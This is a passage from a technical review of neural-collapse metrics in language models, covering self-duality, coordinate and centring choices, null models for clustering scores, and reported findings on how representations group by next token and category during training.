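The example fails only at the third step. Its MᵀM is diag(24, 18). Dividing the two coordinates of the class means by 24 and 18 gives the output rows above, up to a factor of 6. These are the best rows for classes that have shrunk to their means. The squared distance of 0.021 comes entirely from the difference between 24 and 18. Zhu and colleagues' score is 0 for any such output layer, provided the class means span K − 1 dimensions.

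Spread within classes also turns the rows away from the class means. If the first coordinate in the example had an additional within-class variance of 100, it would be too noisy to rely on, so the best row for B would be almost vertical and its cosine with the class mean would be 0.85. Noise can therefore give even the best row a low cosine. Papyan and colleagues give a second proof for cross-entropy, but it also assumes full collapse and a simplex ETF, so neither proof applies to ordinary language models.

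### Uniform duality

Wu and Papyan found that the average cosine in their models did not improve with width, but the cosines became more similar across tokens. They call this similarity uniform duality and measure it by the coefficient of variation of the cosines, which is 0.004 in the example.

A low coefficient of variation does not establish that the class means align with the output weights, since the coefficient is also zero if every cosine is 0.1. It can also change when the spread does not. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.25 for a mean cosine of 0.2 and 0.5 for a mean cosine of 0.1. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately is clearer.

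*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early application that used the standard deviation alone. It compared BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with three versions of BERT trained to reduce gender bias. On 425 gender-related words, the standard deviation was lower in all three versions than in the original, for example 0.070 instead of 0.096. On the whole vocabulary, it was lower in two versions and higher in one. In one version, it fell by 0.007 on the gender-related words but by 0.013 on 425 random words, so the change in that version was not specific to gender.

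Xu and colleagues then added the standard deviation to the training loss as a penalty. In a test of sentence completions, all three versions moved closer to choosing stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words equally often. The largest change was a drop in stereotyped choices from 56.9% to 55.4%. The researchers attribute this to closer alignment, but the penalty depends only on how similar the cosines are to each other, not on how high they are.

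### Two changes that leave every prediction the same

Adding (1, 0) to every output row in the example gives (2, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). All three logits of a context change by that context's first coordinate, so no probability changes. But the squared distance rises from 0.021 to 0.547, because the squared norm of W grows from 3.5 to 6.5 while the sum of the dot products stays at 12. The sum stays the same because the centred class means add up to zero.

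The other change doubles the first coordinate of every representation and halves the first coordinate of every output row. The factors cancel in each logit, so the probabilities again stay the same. The class means are now (8, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), and the squared distance is 0.541.

| Score | Original | (1, 0) added to every row | First coordinate doubled, rows halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.021 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
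| Mean cosine | 0.995 | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Coefficient of variation of the cosines | 0.004 | 0.358 | 0.124 |
| Product score of Zhu and colleagues | 0 | 0.765 | 0 |
| Kothapalli's version | 0.048 | 0.751 | 0.199 |

### Centring the output rows

Subtracting the average row from all rows undoes the first change, so the output rows need centring as well as the class means.

The shared component is large in real models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked the unembedding matrices of Pythia and OLMo-2 models through training. After the early steps, the average row grew until it pointed almost exactly along the matrix's dominant direction. This made the cosines between rows positive on average, and centring removed the effect. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.518 between the unembedding rows and their average,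 and therefore centres the rows before scaling them to length 1. If the shared component is at right angles to the class means, a cosine of 0.518 reduces a perfect alignment from 1 to 0.86.

The growth of the average row is surprising, because plain gradient descent on the loss would leave it unchanged and weight decay would shrink it. For each context, gradient descent moves row c along h by an amount proportional to 1 − p_c if c is the correct token and to −p_c otherwise. These amounts add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the average row does not move. Adam and related optimisers rescale the step of each weight separately, so the steps no longer have to cancel, which may be why the average row grows.

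Both averages should cover the same classes and weight them the same way. In the variant of the example with eight contexts in class A, weighting classes by count when centring the class means but not the output weights raises the squared distance from 0.021 to 0.254, although the model is the same.

Comparing differences avoids the choice of a centre. For two tokens a and b, we take the cosine between w_a − w_b and μ_a − μ_b, so any vector added to all rows or to all class means cancels. In the example, this cosine is 0.992 for A and B and 1 for B and C. It would also test Abrahao's assumption that output rows and token means move together. He argues for this to connect his information floor, which requires contexts to spread along w_a − w_b, with his data, in which the spread between token means tracks the information.

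### Which coordinates to use

Centring does not undo the second change. Applying any invertible linear map to the representations and its inverse to the output rows leaves the logits unchanged. In the example, multiplying the second coordinate of the representations by 1.155 and dividing the second coordinate of the rows by 1.155 turns both sets of vectors into exact equilateral triangles, and the squared distance between them is 0. With an extreme stretch, the squared distance approaches 2. The same predictions can therefore occur with perfect self-duality or with almost none. The product score of Zhu and colleagues doesn't change under such maps, but only because it doesn't test whether the vectors match.

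Using a self-duality score requires a reason to prefer the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors, and regularisation provides one. Suppose training penalises the squared entries of both the output rows and the representations, and one coordinate adds a to the first penalty and b to the second. Multiplying that coordinate of the representations by t, and dividing the same coordinate of the output rows by t to keep the outputs unchanged, changes the total to a/t² + bt², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The penalties therefore fix the stretch in every direction and leave only rotations free, which do not affect the scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that at every global minimum of their simplified model, each representation is a fixed positive multiple of its class's output row.

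Ordinary training penalises weights but not representations, though Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties on the earlier layers limit the representations indirectly. This argument is weaker for language models, where a final normalisation layer sets the length of the representation regardless of the size of the earlier weights.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, also remove this freedom, by scaling the output rows and the representations to length 1. Otherwise, a network can lower its weight penalty by shrinking the rows and enlarging the representations, without improving any angle. With loss functions built on this constraint, their image classifiers reached at least 95% on the collapse metrics.

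Most language models normalise only the representations, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which is the same kind of change as doubling the coordinate in the example. Before the gains are applied, the representations have equal lengths, and stretching a coordinate would generally break this. That is a reason to measure at that point and move the gains into the output rows. Measuring after the gains is also defensible, because the unembedding multiplies those vectors. If the two measurements disagree, the result depends on the choice of coordinates and is weak evidence about the model.

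### Tied embeddings, missing biases and rare tokens

**Tied embeddings.** A language model also has an input embedding for each token, the vector that represents the token when the model reads it. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in several models that learn them separately, and found that the two were largely at right angles. In such models, only the output matrix is suitable for a self-duality score.

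Other models use one matrix for both purposes. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-3B-base as an example. The vector for "York" then has to represent "York" when the model reads it, and also match contexts that end in "New". This double role could pull the vector away from its class mean. *Representational Capacity* reports that nearly all models whose token vectors were far from orthogonal were tied. But some tied models did not have this problem and some untied ones did, so the cause is unclear. Training the same architecture with and without tying would show how much it affects self-duality.

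**Missing biases.** In a classifier with biases b_c, the logits are the sum of W(h − μ_G) and a constant vector, Wμ_G + b. Zhu and colleagues measure the length of this vector, which is zero if the biases cancel the effect of the global mean. Wu and Papyan's models have no output biases, so the rows of W must also encode any fixed preference for frequent tokens.

Suppose the global mean in the example lies one unit along a third axis, and token A needs a fixed bonus of 2 logits. Its row becomes (1, 0, 2), and the cosine with its centred class mean falls from 1 to 0.45. Centring the rows raises the cosine only to 0.60, because the bonus differs between tokens. Removing the component along μ_G from all rows restores the cosine to 1. In a real model, one should remove this component from the class means too, which discards any class differences in that direction.

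**Unseen tokens.** Some output rows have no class mean because their tokens never occur in the data. The models of Wu and Papyan have 50,257 rows, one per token, but only 29,233 of the tokens occur in TinyStories. The other 21,024 are never the correct answer, so every gradient step pushes their rows away from the current representation. These rows are likely to drift in a common direction, and including them in the average row would shift the centre for all other tokens.

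Sampling noise also lowers the cosine for tokens that occur only a few times. Setting a minimum count excludes these tokens from the average, and plotting the cosine against token frequency shows how much the result depends on that minimum.

### Agreement with the nearest class mean

The fourth property of neural collapse concerns decisions instead of directions. Nearest-mean agreement is the share of contexts for which the output layer and the nearest-class-mean rule choose the same class:

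agreement = (1/N) × number of contexts h with argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) = argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖

Here N is the number of contexts, argmax_c picks the class with the highest logit, and argmin_c picks the class with the closest mean. Papyan and colleagues instead plot the share of test images on which the two rules disagree. Wu and Papyan compute agreement without output biases.

By the earlier expansion of the squared distance, the nearest-mean rule is itself a linear classifier. It chooses the class with the largest value of

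μ_c · h − ½‖μ_c‖²,

so its weight vectors are the class means, and its biases penalise long ones. Self-duality alone therefore does not guarantee agreement, because the biases can differ.

Agreement is not accuracy, because the formula does not include the correct token. Kothapalli nevertheless describes the share of disagreements as the fraction of misclassified points, and Xu and colleagues describe their version as prediction accuracy. Four small cases show how far agreement and accuracy can differ.

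| Case | Accuracy of the output layer | Accuracy of the nearest-mean rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class example | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two types of context, each followed by its likelier token in 75% of cases | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Classes with points (5, 5), (−5, −5) and (6, 5), (−4, −5) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A comma and a rare competitor | 95% | 55% | 50% |

In the second case, both rules always choose the more likely token, so they make the same mistake a quarter of the time. The third case is the pair of classes described earlier, which a linear layer can separate but the nearest-mean rule cannot.

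The last case is typical of language. Suppose a comma follows context type X in 90% of cases and "there" follows it in the other 10%, while an equally frequent type Y is always followed by a comma. Suppose also that the representations of each type have collapsed to a single point. The mean for "there" then lies exactly at X, and the mean for the comma lies about halfway between X and Y. The nearest-mean rule chooses "there" after every X, although the comma is nine times as likely. Agreement can therefore be incomplete even when the representations have collapsed and the predictions are correct. In a large vocabulary, many rare tokens could have class means close to one kind of context.

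Measuring agreement doesn't require centring, because adding the same vector to every output row doesn't change any decision and the nearest-mean rule depends only on distances. Representations entering the output layer should stay uncentred unless the biases compensate, because a shift changes the logits of different classes by different amounts. Agreement does depend on the choice of coordinates. In the third case, replacing the first coordinate with the difference between the two coordinates moves the first class to (0, 5) and (0, −5) and the second to (1, 5) and (1, −5). The output weights can be adjusted to keep the predictions the same, but agreement still rises from 50% to 100%.

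## Testing a score against null models and artefacts

No collapse score has a fixed threshold that separates structure from no structure. Suppose k-means splits a very large number of points from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 into two clusters. It cuts the curve in the middle, so the cluster means lie at −0.80 and 0.80 and each cluster has a variance of 0.36. The CDNV is 0.36/2.55 = 0.14, far lower than the 4.62 that Abrahao measured for ten clusters in Pythia-70M, even though a bell curve contains no groups.

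A score therefore needs a null model: data without the structure in question, on which one repeats the whole procedure, including any clustering. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual test. With B null data sets,

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 null data sets matches the real score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 null data sets, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trivial difference can still have a small p, so the size of the difference matters too.

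The table lists four null models, roughly from the weakest to the strictest.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it rules out if the real score is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture, text and classes | The text and the architecture alone produce the grouping |
| Shuffled labels | All vectors and the size of each class | Any classes of these sizes would score as well |
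| Shuffles within frequency bands | Also the mix of rare and frequent tokens in each category | Token frequency produces the score |
| Gaussian cloud | Number of tokens, their mean and their covariance | k-means would find equally good clusters in any cloud of this shape |

### Untrained networks

The first null model is the same network with random weights, measured on the same text. Its representations still have some structure, because an untrained transformer passes on the input vector of each token, so contexts that end in the same word get similar representations. For example, "York" often follows "New", so the contexts that precede "York" already resemble each other before training.

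*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper compares BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies by training linear classifiers on their representations. In telling positive from negative film reviews, classifiers trained on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than those trained on the random copies. In identifying parts of speech, they did significantly better than the copies only at the middle layers.

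Randomising only some of the weights gives a more specific comparison. In a test on Pythia-160M, researchers predicted the coordinates of places from their names, keeping the trained input vectors but randomising the transformer blocks. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the last random block still explained 38%. Only variance explained beyond this baseline is evidence that the trained blocks learned something about location.

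Abrahao reports that trained models have about ten times as much category structure as untrained ones. His figures support this for OLMo-2, where the between-category share was 0.2% before training and 10.8% at the end of the main training stage. In Pythia, however, the share was about 3% before training and ended at roughly 5% to 11%, depending on the model. Both comparisons use clusters from the final model. Running k-means on the untrained vectors themselves would probably have given higher initial shares and smaller gaps.

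One well-known claim about unembedding rows lost support when later work added the missing null models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reported that categories such as kinds of animals form simplices in Gemma-2B, and that the direction of a broad concept is at right angles to the differences within it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* ran the same code on five nonsense categories of randomly chosen words, and then on a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Both produced the same shapes. The method first whitens the rows, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction, which pushes them towards right angles. Even without whitening, random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with cosines of only about 0.02 in size.

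### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels at random leaves the trained vectors and the size of each class unchanged. One can shuffle next-token labels among contexts or category labels among tokens.

With N contexts and C token classes, shuffling the next-token labels gives an average between-token share of (C − 1)/(N − 1). This is about 0.1% for Abrahao's training split, while the measured share in Pythia-410M is 16.5%. The gap shows only that representations are related to the next token, which few people would doubt. Part of the gap may come from topic, since a rare name can occur ten times in one article and nowhere else. Shuffling labels only within each document keeps this topic effect in the null model.

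Shuffling category labels among tokens is more informative. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested how well the sign of a single coordinate separates the words of a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and the best coordinate in Qwen3.5 4B reached 0.874 on average. For 100 random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile of the best scores was 0.646. The random sets score well above 0.5 because the procedure picks the best of 2,560 coordinates. With 50 tokens, chance moves a typical coordinate's score by about 0.035. The largest of 2,560 such deviations is about 3.5 times that, which gives a best score of about 0.62.

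Choosing the best layer has the same effect. If each of 24 independent layers has a 5% chance of passing a threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 71%. The chance is lower in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied this problem for similarity scores between two networks, where researchers often report the best pair of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, and wider ones score higher by chance. The paper's correction is to repeat the search for the best pair in every shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. After this correction, most of the reported convergence between vision and language models disappeared on global measures, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. A collapse study can either fix the layer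 in advance or include the choice of layer in the null model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends random rotations as a null model that takes little compute. These are useless for most collapse scores, because rotating all representations leaves every distance, norm and angle unchanged. They do work for testing self-duality if only the centred class means are rotated, and not the unembedding rows. This preserves the geometry within each set but destroys the match between them, so the cosines between class means and their unembedding rows scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d.

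### Matching frequency and other properties

A plain shuffle mixes rare and frequent tokens, but real categories contain them in different proportions. Rare tokens have longer centred means, so the difference in proportions alone could explain why Abrahao found shorter means for categories with more occurrences.

He therefore sorted the tokens into four frequency bands and shuffled category labels only within each band. The correlation between a category's norm and its number of occurrences averaged −0.61 for the real categories and −0.44 for the shuffled ones, so token frequency accounts for roughly 70% of the relationship.

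The remaining evidence is weak. The real correlation was more negative than the null average in 13 of 14 models, but no single model's result was conclusive. Abrahao combined the results by Stouffer's method, which converts each one to a standard score, adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number. The combined score was −2.9, which means that the correlation was on average only 0.78 standard deviations below the null mean. The results are also not fully independent, because models from one family share a tokenizer, among other things. If the 14 models were equivalent to only three independent ones, the combined score would be about −1.3, which is not significant.

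Four bands also match frequency only roughly. The validation split has about 560 token types, so the top band contains about 140. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is in English, the most frequent token in this band is 140 times as common as the least frequent. Finer bands might explain more of the −0.61.

The angles between category means failed the test. In all 14 models, pairs of frequent categories pointed in more opposite directions than pairs of rare ones. But the shuffled categories showed the same pattern, and the real ones fell on average at the 51st percentile of the null distribution. Agreement across many models therefore does not rule out an artefact that they all share.

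Other properties besides frequency are worth matching. *Learning to Read Out* tested whether a linear classifier can recognise WordNet categories from unembedding rows. Its controls cover token frequency, token length, the norm of the token's row, and whether the token begins with a space. The researchers trained one classifier on these properties alone and another on random token sets with matching properties. For a third control, they shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties.

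In a synthetic language, the training label itself can be the competing explanation for a score. Zhao and colleagues correlate the similarities between representations with a table that counts how many attributes two inputs share. In their language of two colours and four shapes, inputs with the same label share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed network, which retains only the label, has a correlation of 0.71 with this table. To remove this effect, they also compute the correlation without same-label pairs. Full collapse then makes all remaining similarities equal, so any correlation must come from structure across labels.

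### Gaussian clouds with the same covariance

Shuffled labels are an especially weak comparison for clusters from k-means. The algorithm chooses the real clusters to have low variance, and a random partition has no such advantage. A fairer null model gives k-means a cloud without clusters to work on:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the token means.
2. Draw equally many points from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
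3. Run k-means on these points with the same settings.
4. Divide the score of shuffled clusters by the score of the k-means clusters, as for the real data.

Abrahao applied this test to his own evidence. With the standard CDNV, the ratios were as follows:

| Text | Token types per model | Ratio for real token means | Ratio for Gaussian clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation split | About 500–560 | 20–31 | 12–25 |
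| Training split | About 24,000–26,000 | 703–865 | 458–769 |

The Gaussian clouds, which contain no linguistic structure, reach 57% to 92% of the real ratios, so the real clusters are better only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. A ratio of 800 is therefore weaker evidence of learned categories than it looks. Under the CDNV variant that depends on units, the ratios reached 700,000.

Much of the increase between the two rows comes from the size of the vocabulary. The means of shuffled clusters differ only by chance, and they differ less as the clusters grow. The CDNV of shuffled clusters is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tokens per cluster, which rises about 44-fold, from 56 to 2,440. The real ratios rise about 30-fold.

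The CDNV also depends on the shape of the cloud. When k-means splits the bell curve on a line in two, the CDNV is 0.14. For a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions it is 39, because the cut reduces the variance along only one direction. Token means spread much more along some directions than along others, so k-means can produce a lower CDNV than it would for a round cloud, whether or not the tokens form separate groups.

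The Gaussian null model is nevertheless strict, because real clusters also shape the covariance. Suppose two clusters in 100 dimensions have a variance of 1 in every direction and their means are 6 units apart. Their CDNV is 100/36 = 2.8, and their separation raises the total variance along the line between their means from 1 to 10. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance is also elongated in that direction, and k-means splits it into two clusters with a CDNV of 4.0. The real clusters' CDNV is lower by a factor of only 1.45, well within the range Abrahao found, even though they hardly overlap. Compared with a round cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction, the factor would be 14.

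Abrahao treats the excess of 1.1 to 1.75 as a lower bound on learned structure. This assumes that the excess comes from groups. A Gaussian cloud matches only the mean and covariance, so a few tokens far from all the others could also raise the real ratio. Repeating the test without the most distant tokens would show how much they contribute.

The Gaussian null model is suitable only for clusters that an algorithm finds. Its simulated points aren't words, so they have no part of speech or any other category from outside the model. A matched shuffle is the strictest of the four comparisons for such categories.

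### Clustering and scoring the same vectors

Using the same vectors to find clusters and to score them is circular. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single Gaussian distribution, divided them into three clusters, and applied a standard test for a difference between two cluster means. Over 2,000 repetitions, the test gave far too many small p-values.

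Dividing the points into two sets does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one set, assigned each point in the other set to the nearest cluster, and tested only the second set, but the p-values were still much too small. Each point in the second set is labelled by its position, so the groups differ by construction.

The solution is to divide each item's measurements instead. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) do this for cells, each with a count for every gene, in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They split every count at random into two parts, find cell types from the first part and test for differences between those types in the second. Every cell thus gets a label from data that are not used in the test, though the two parts are independent only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

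Tokens can be divided similarly because each token occurs in many contexts. One can assign each document to one of two halves, compute every token's mean vector in each half, and cluster the means from the first half. The score is then computed on the means from the second half, using the cluster labels from the first. This requires no Poisson assumption because the halves contain different documents.

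This procedure removes clusters that exist only because of sampling noise, but not the advantage that k-means gets from an elongated cloud. If the true token means are spread along a line without gaps, the clusters from the first half will reappear in the second and score well there. For tokens with at least 50 contexts, noise is a fairly small part of the distance between means, so the shape of the cloud is probably the larger problem in Abrahao's data. A study that uses clustering needs both the split into halves and the Gaussian comparison.

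Categories defined outside the model, such as parts of speech, avoid the circularity but do not protect against errors in the formula. Abrahao's part-of-speech control, for example, reproduced the units artefact.

### Missing tokens and identical checkpoints

Null models do not catch every mistake in the data. In the withdrawn version of his paper, Abrahao reported a detector that used distances to the category means to identify documents from an unfamiliar source. Its score, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar document above a random familiar one, was 0.91 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

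However, only about 500 frequent token types had precomputed distances, and all other tokens received the same fallback value. Suppose the covered tokens have an average distance of 1 in every document and the fallback value is 2. A document with 30% uncovered tokens then scores 1.30, and one with 45% scores 1.45, even though the geometry is identical. The unfamiliar texts did contain more uncovered tokens, and the detector was measuring that difference. When Abrahao counted only covered tokens, the detector's score fell to 0.36–0.45, which is worse than chance. Changing only the fallback value moved the detector's score between 0.5 and 0.97.

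The eight identical copies of Pythia-2.8B, supposedly from different points in training, are a similar case. A reader could have taken their flat curve as evidence that the structure forms early and then stays constant. Abrahao excluded this model. For the other Pythia models, which he had extracted before he began comparing fingerprints of the weights, he checked only that the curves were not constant. Comparing fingerprints would also reveal a single duplicate among otherwise different versions, which that check would miss.

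### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Formula | The exact definition, including constants, exponents and how pairs or classes are averaged |
| Classes | The rule that assigns labels; for clusters, the algorithm, the number of clusters and the data used to find them |
| Counts | Contexts per class, the minimum count, and the share of the vocabulary and of the text covered |
| Centring | Which mean was subtracted, with what weights, and from which vectors |
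| Layer | The layer, whether before or after the final normalisation, and how it was chosen |
| Null model | What was randomised, what stayed fixed, how many repetitions, and the null scores themselves |
| Uncertainty | An interval from resampling whole documents, and how far the models compared are independent |

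## What the metrics have found in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text don't reach the full collapse seen in image classifiers, but they differ in how tightly they group their contexts, and the grouping changes during training. Wu and Papyan compared 230 small models to find out whether tighter grouping goes with better predictions. Abrahao measured larger models that others had trained, and Zhao and colleagues followed networks as they learned artificial languages. The last two studies both found that broad categories form early in training and then weaken, but they describe the end of training differently.

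### Collapse and validation loss in small models

Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, combining six widths, from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, with five depths, from 1 to 12 layers. Training lasted 1, 3 or 10 passes through the 470 million tokens of TinyStories, with weak or strong weight decay. The classes are the 29,233 possible next tokens. They chose children's stories because models this small can learn them; models they trained on WikiText-103 had trouble producing coherent sentences. They measured performance only by validation loss, the cross-entropy on stories held out from training.

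Larger models and longer training lower the loss and also change the collapse scores, so loss and collapse could be related only because both depend on size and training time. Wu and Papyan therefore also compared 21 models that differ only in the random order of their training data. Each has two layers and 768 dimensions and was trained for one pass over the data with weak weight decay. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in loss explained by a fit to the score. The p-values come from a permutation test with 10,000 trials.

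| Score | R² across all 230 models | R² across 21 random seeds | p-value for the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDNV variant with D⁴ | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Nearest-mean agreement | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Uniform duality | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Self-duality | negligible | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Inequality of angles | noisy relationship | 0.22 | 0.032 |
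| Inequality of norms | some relationship | 0.03 | 0.49 |

A shared cause can produce a high R² between the score and the loss across models of different sizes, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Suppose size and training time add the same component, with variance 23, to both the loss and the score, and each also has independent noise with variance 1. The correlation is then 23/24, so R² is 0.92. Among models of the same size and training time, the shared component is constant and the correlation is zero. Uniform duality fits this pattern, and Wu and Papyan suspect that it mainly reflects model capacity. Uniform duality improved with width but got worse with depth.

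However, R² would also fall among the seeds if the relationship were genuine, because models that differ only in the order of their data are very similar. An R² of 0.92 means that the score explains 11.5 times as much of the variance in loss as it leaves unexplained. If the score's standard deviation were seven times smaller among the seeds, the same slope and noise would give an R² of 0.19. The drop from 0.92 to 0.19 therefore doesn't establish that size explains the relationship. Comparing the slopes of the two fits would be more informative than comparing their R² values.

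Self-duality, by contrast, has no clear relationship with loss across model sizes, but it accounts for about a third of the variation in loss among the seeds. A score can vary with width for reasons unrelated to performance, which can obscure a relationship between the two that exists at a fixed width.

Because Wu and Papyan tested seven scores on the same 21 models, some p-values below 0.05 could arise by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007. Nearest-mean agreement and hyperspherical uniformity pass easily, self-duality passes narrowly, and the CDNV variant and the inequality of angles fail. All of this evidence comes from one small architecture trained for a single pass through the data, and Wu and Papyan caution that it may not carry over to larger models.

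Longer vectors in wider models could also account for part of the CDNV variant's R² of 0.92, because the variant falls when representations merely get longer. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Wu and Papyan report. The norms of the class means grew with width and training time but only slightly with depth, and the variant also fell more with width than with depth. The R² needs to be recomputed with the standard CDNV. Overall length does not affect hyperspherical uniformity, and it does not directly affect nearest-mean agreement if the output layer has no biases and the class means lengthen along with the representations.

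The units also make the values hard to interpret, because a value near zero may not indicate collapse. In a 12-layer model with 1,024 dimensions, trained for ten passes, the variant averages 0.00018. Wu and Papyan list an average norm of about 107 for this model's centred class means. If that norm is in the units of the representations, two means at right angles have a squared distance of about 22,800. Multiplying the variant by this distance gives an ordinary CDNV of about 4, which is far from collapse.

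Wu and Papyan also found that 13 of 15 words with several meanings, such as "bank" and "light", had a shorter centred mean in this model than the average token. They attribute this to conflicting uses, which pull the mean towards the centre. But several of these words are common, and frequent tokens tend to have shorter means anyway. Comparing them with single-meaning words of the same frequency would separate the two explanations.

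Changing the grouping directly would give stronger evidence than either comparison. Stronger weight decay increased most of the collapse properties, and Zhang and Papyan's Laplacian heads made contexts with the same next token more separable. But both changes also affect other parts of the model, so even if the loss fell, the tighter grouping might not be the cause.

### Where the variance lies in larger models

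Abrahao measured 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He split the variance of their representations into the shares within next-token classes, between tokens in the same category, and between ten k-means categories.

| Models | Within token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (7 models) | 80–91% | 4–9% | 5–11% |
| GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large | 79–91% | 5–10% | 4–12% |
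| Qwen2.5 (3 models) | 80–85% | 8–11% | 7–10% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69% | 4% | 28% |

In every model, most of the variance lies among contexts with the same next token. GPT-2 XL is the exception in the last row, but its class means lie almost on one line, so its high between-category share doesn't indicate clearer categories.

The shares have no consistent relationship with model size. The rank correlation between size and the between-category share is −0.46 in Pythia, −0.50 in Qwen2.5 and +0.80 in GPT-2 (+0.50 without GPT-2 XL). Each correlation is based on three to seven models. The number of token types has little effect. In the eight models that Abrahao measured on both samples, going from about 500 types to about 25,000 changed the within-token share by at most 1.3 percentage points.

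Abrahao concludes that the text, not the model's capacity, determines the allocation. The stable shares fit this explanation but do not test it, because all the models learned from broadly similar text. Training one architecture on several corpora with different amounts of ambiguity would test it.

In the same runs, much of the cross-entropy loss comes from choosing a token within its cluster. With ten clusters of frequent tokens, this choice accounts for 59–64% of the loss in the four models Abrahao analysed. With 50 clusters, it accounts for 43–53%, since smaller clusters leave fewer tokens to choose from. On the larger vocabulary, the shares are 73–75% with ten clusters and 58–62% with 50.

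### Token means spread out where context decides

The information floor implies that a category's contexts must spread out if the choice between its tokens depends on context. It does not specify whether the spread lies within tokens or between their means. Abrahao tested this by comparing categories. For each one he computed how much the context reduces the uncertainty about the token:

I = H(q̄) − average of H(q)

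Here q is the model's distribution over the category's tokens in one context, q̄ is the average of q over contexts, and H is entropy. H(q̄) is therefore the uncertainty before seeing the context.

He then correlated I with the spread of the token means around their category mean. The rank correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 with ten clusters, and from 0.58 to 0.85 with more categories. Neither the total spread within a category nor the spread within tokens had a consistent relationship with I.

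Abrahao checked several other explanations:

| Possible objection | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large or varied categories have more of everything | Hold entropy, frequency and number of token types constant, with 50 clusters | Partial correlation of 0.755 |
| Pooling categories from several models exaggerates the evidence | Shuffle I among the categories of each model 20,000 times | No shuffle reached the observed value of 0.70 |
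| I and the spread both come from the same model | Estimate I from word counts in the text | Partial correlation of 0.68 |
| The result restates one model's geometry | Use I from one model to predict the spread in another, with parts of speech | Positive in all 12 ordered pairs, median 0.76 |
| The clusters come from the representations | Use WordNet supersenses instead | Correlations of 0.64–0.83 |
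| Only Wikipedia text gives this result | Repeat on a sample of the Pile | Positive in all 12 cases with more than ten categories, median 0.61 |

The number of likely tokens alone is a much weaker predictor of the spread of the means. With 50 clusters, the entropy before the context is known had a correlation of 0.27–0.36 with the spread, compared with 0.62–0.85 for I. Determiners and words that open sentences are the clearest cases of a large spread. Their entropy is 2 to 4 nats before the context is known, and the context reduces it to 0.2–0.6 nats.

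These checks make coincidence unlikely, but the correlation has a simpler explanation than the information floor. In the earlier example, two equally frequent types of context, X and Y, have representations a distance D apart. Tokens a and b are also equally frequent. Token a follows X in a share p of its occurrences, and token b follows X in a share 1 − p of its occurrences.

| p | Information I | Spread between token means | Spread within tokens | Total spread |
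|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 nats | 0.01 D² | 0.24 D² | 0.25 D² |
| 0.75 | 0.13 nats | 0.06 D² | 0.19 D² | 0.25 D² |
| 0.9 | 0.37 nats | 0.16 D² | 0.09 D² | 0.25 D² |

When the context is more informative about the token, a and b follow more distinct sets of contexts, so their means move apart while the total spread stays the same. This reproduces both Abrahao's main result and the absence of a relationship with total spread, assuming only that the model represents X and Y differently. Abrahao notes that the floor does not imply where the spread should appear. The correlation is therefore good evidence that distances between token means reflect what the context determines, but weak evidence that the floor forces the means apart.

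### Category structure rises, falls and partly returns

The shares in finished models are stable across sizes, but they change greatly during training. Abrahao computed them for saved versions of six Pythia models and for 14 saved versions of OLMo-2 1B. He formed the categories once, from the token means of the final version, and applied them to all earlier versions, so any change in the share comes from the representations and not from new clusters.

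| Stage | Between-category share in Pythia | Between-category share in OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 3% | 0.2% |
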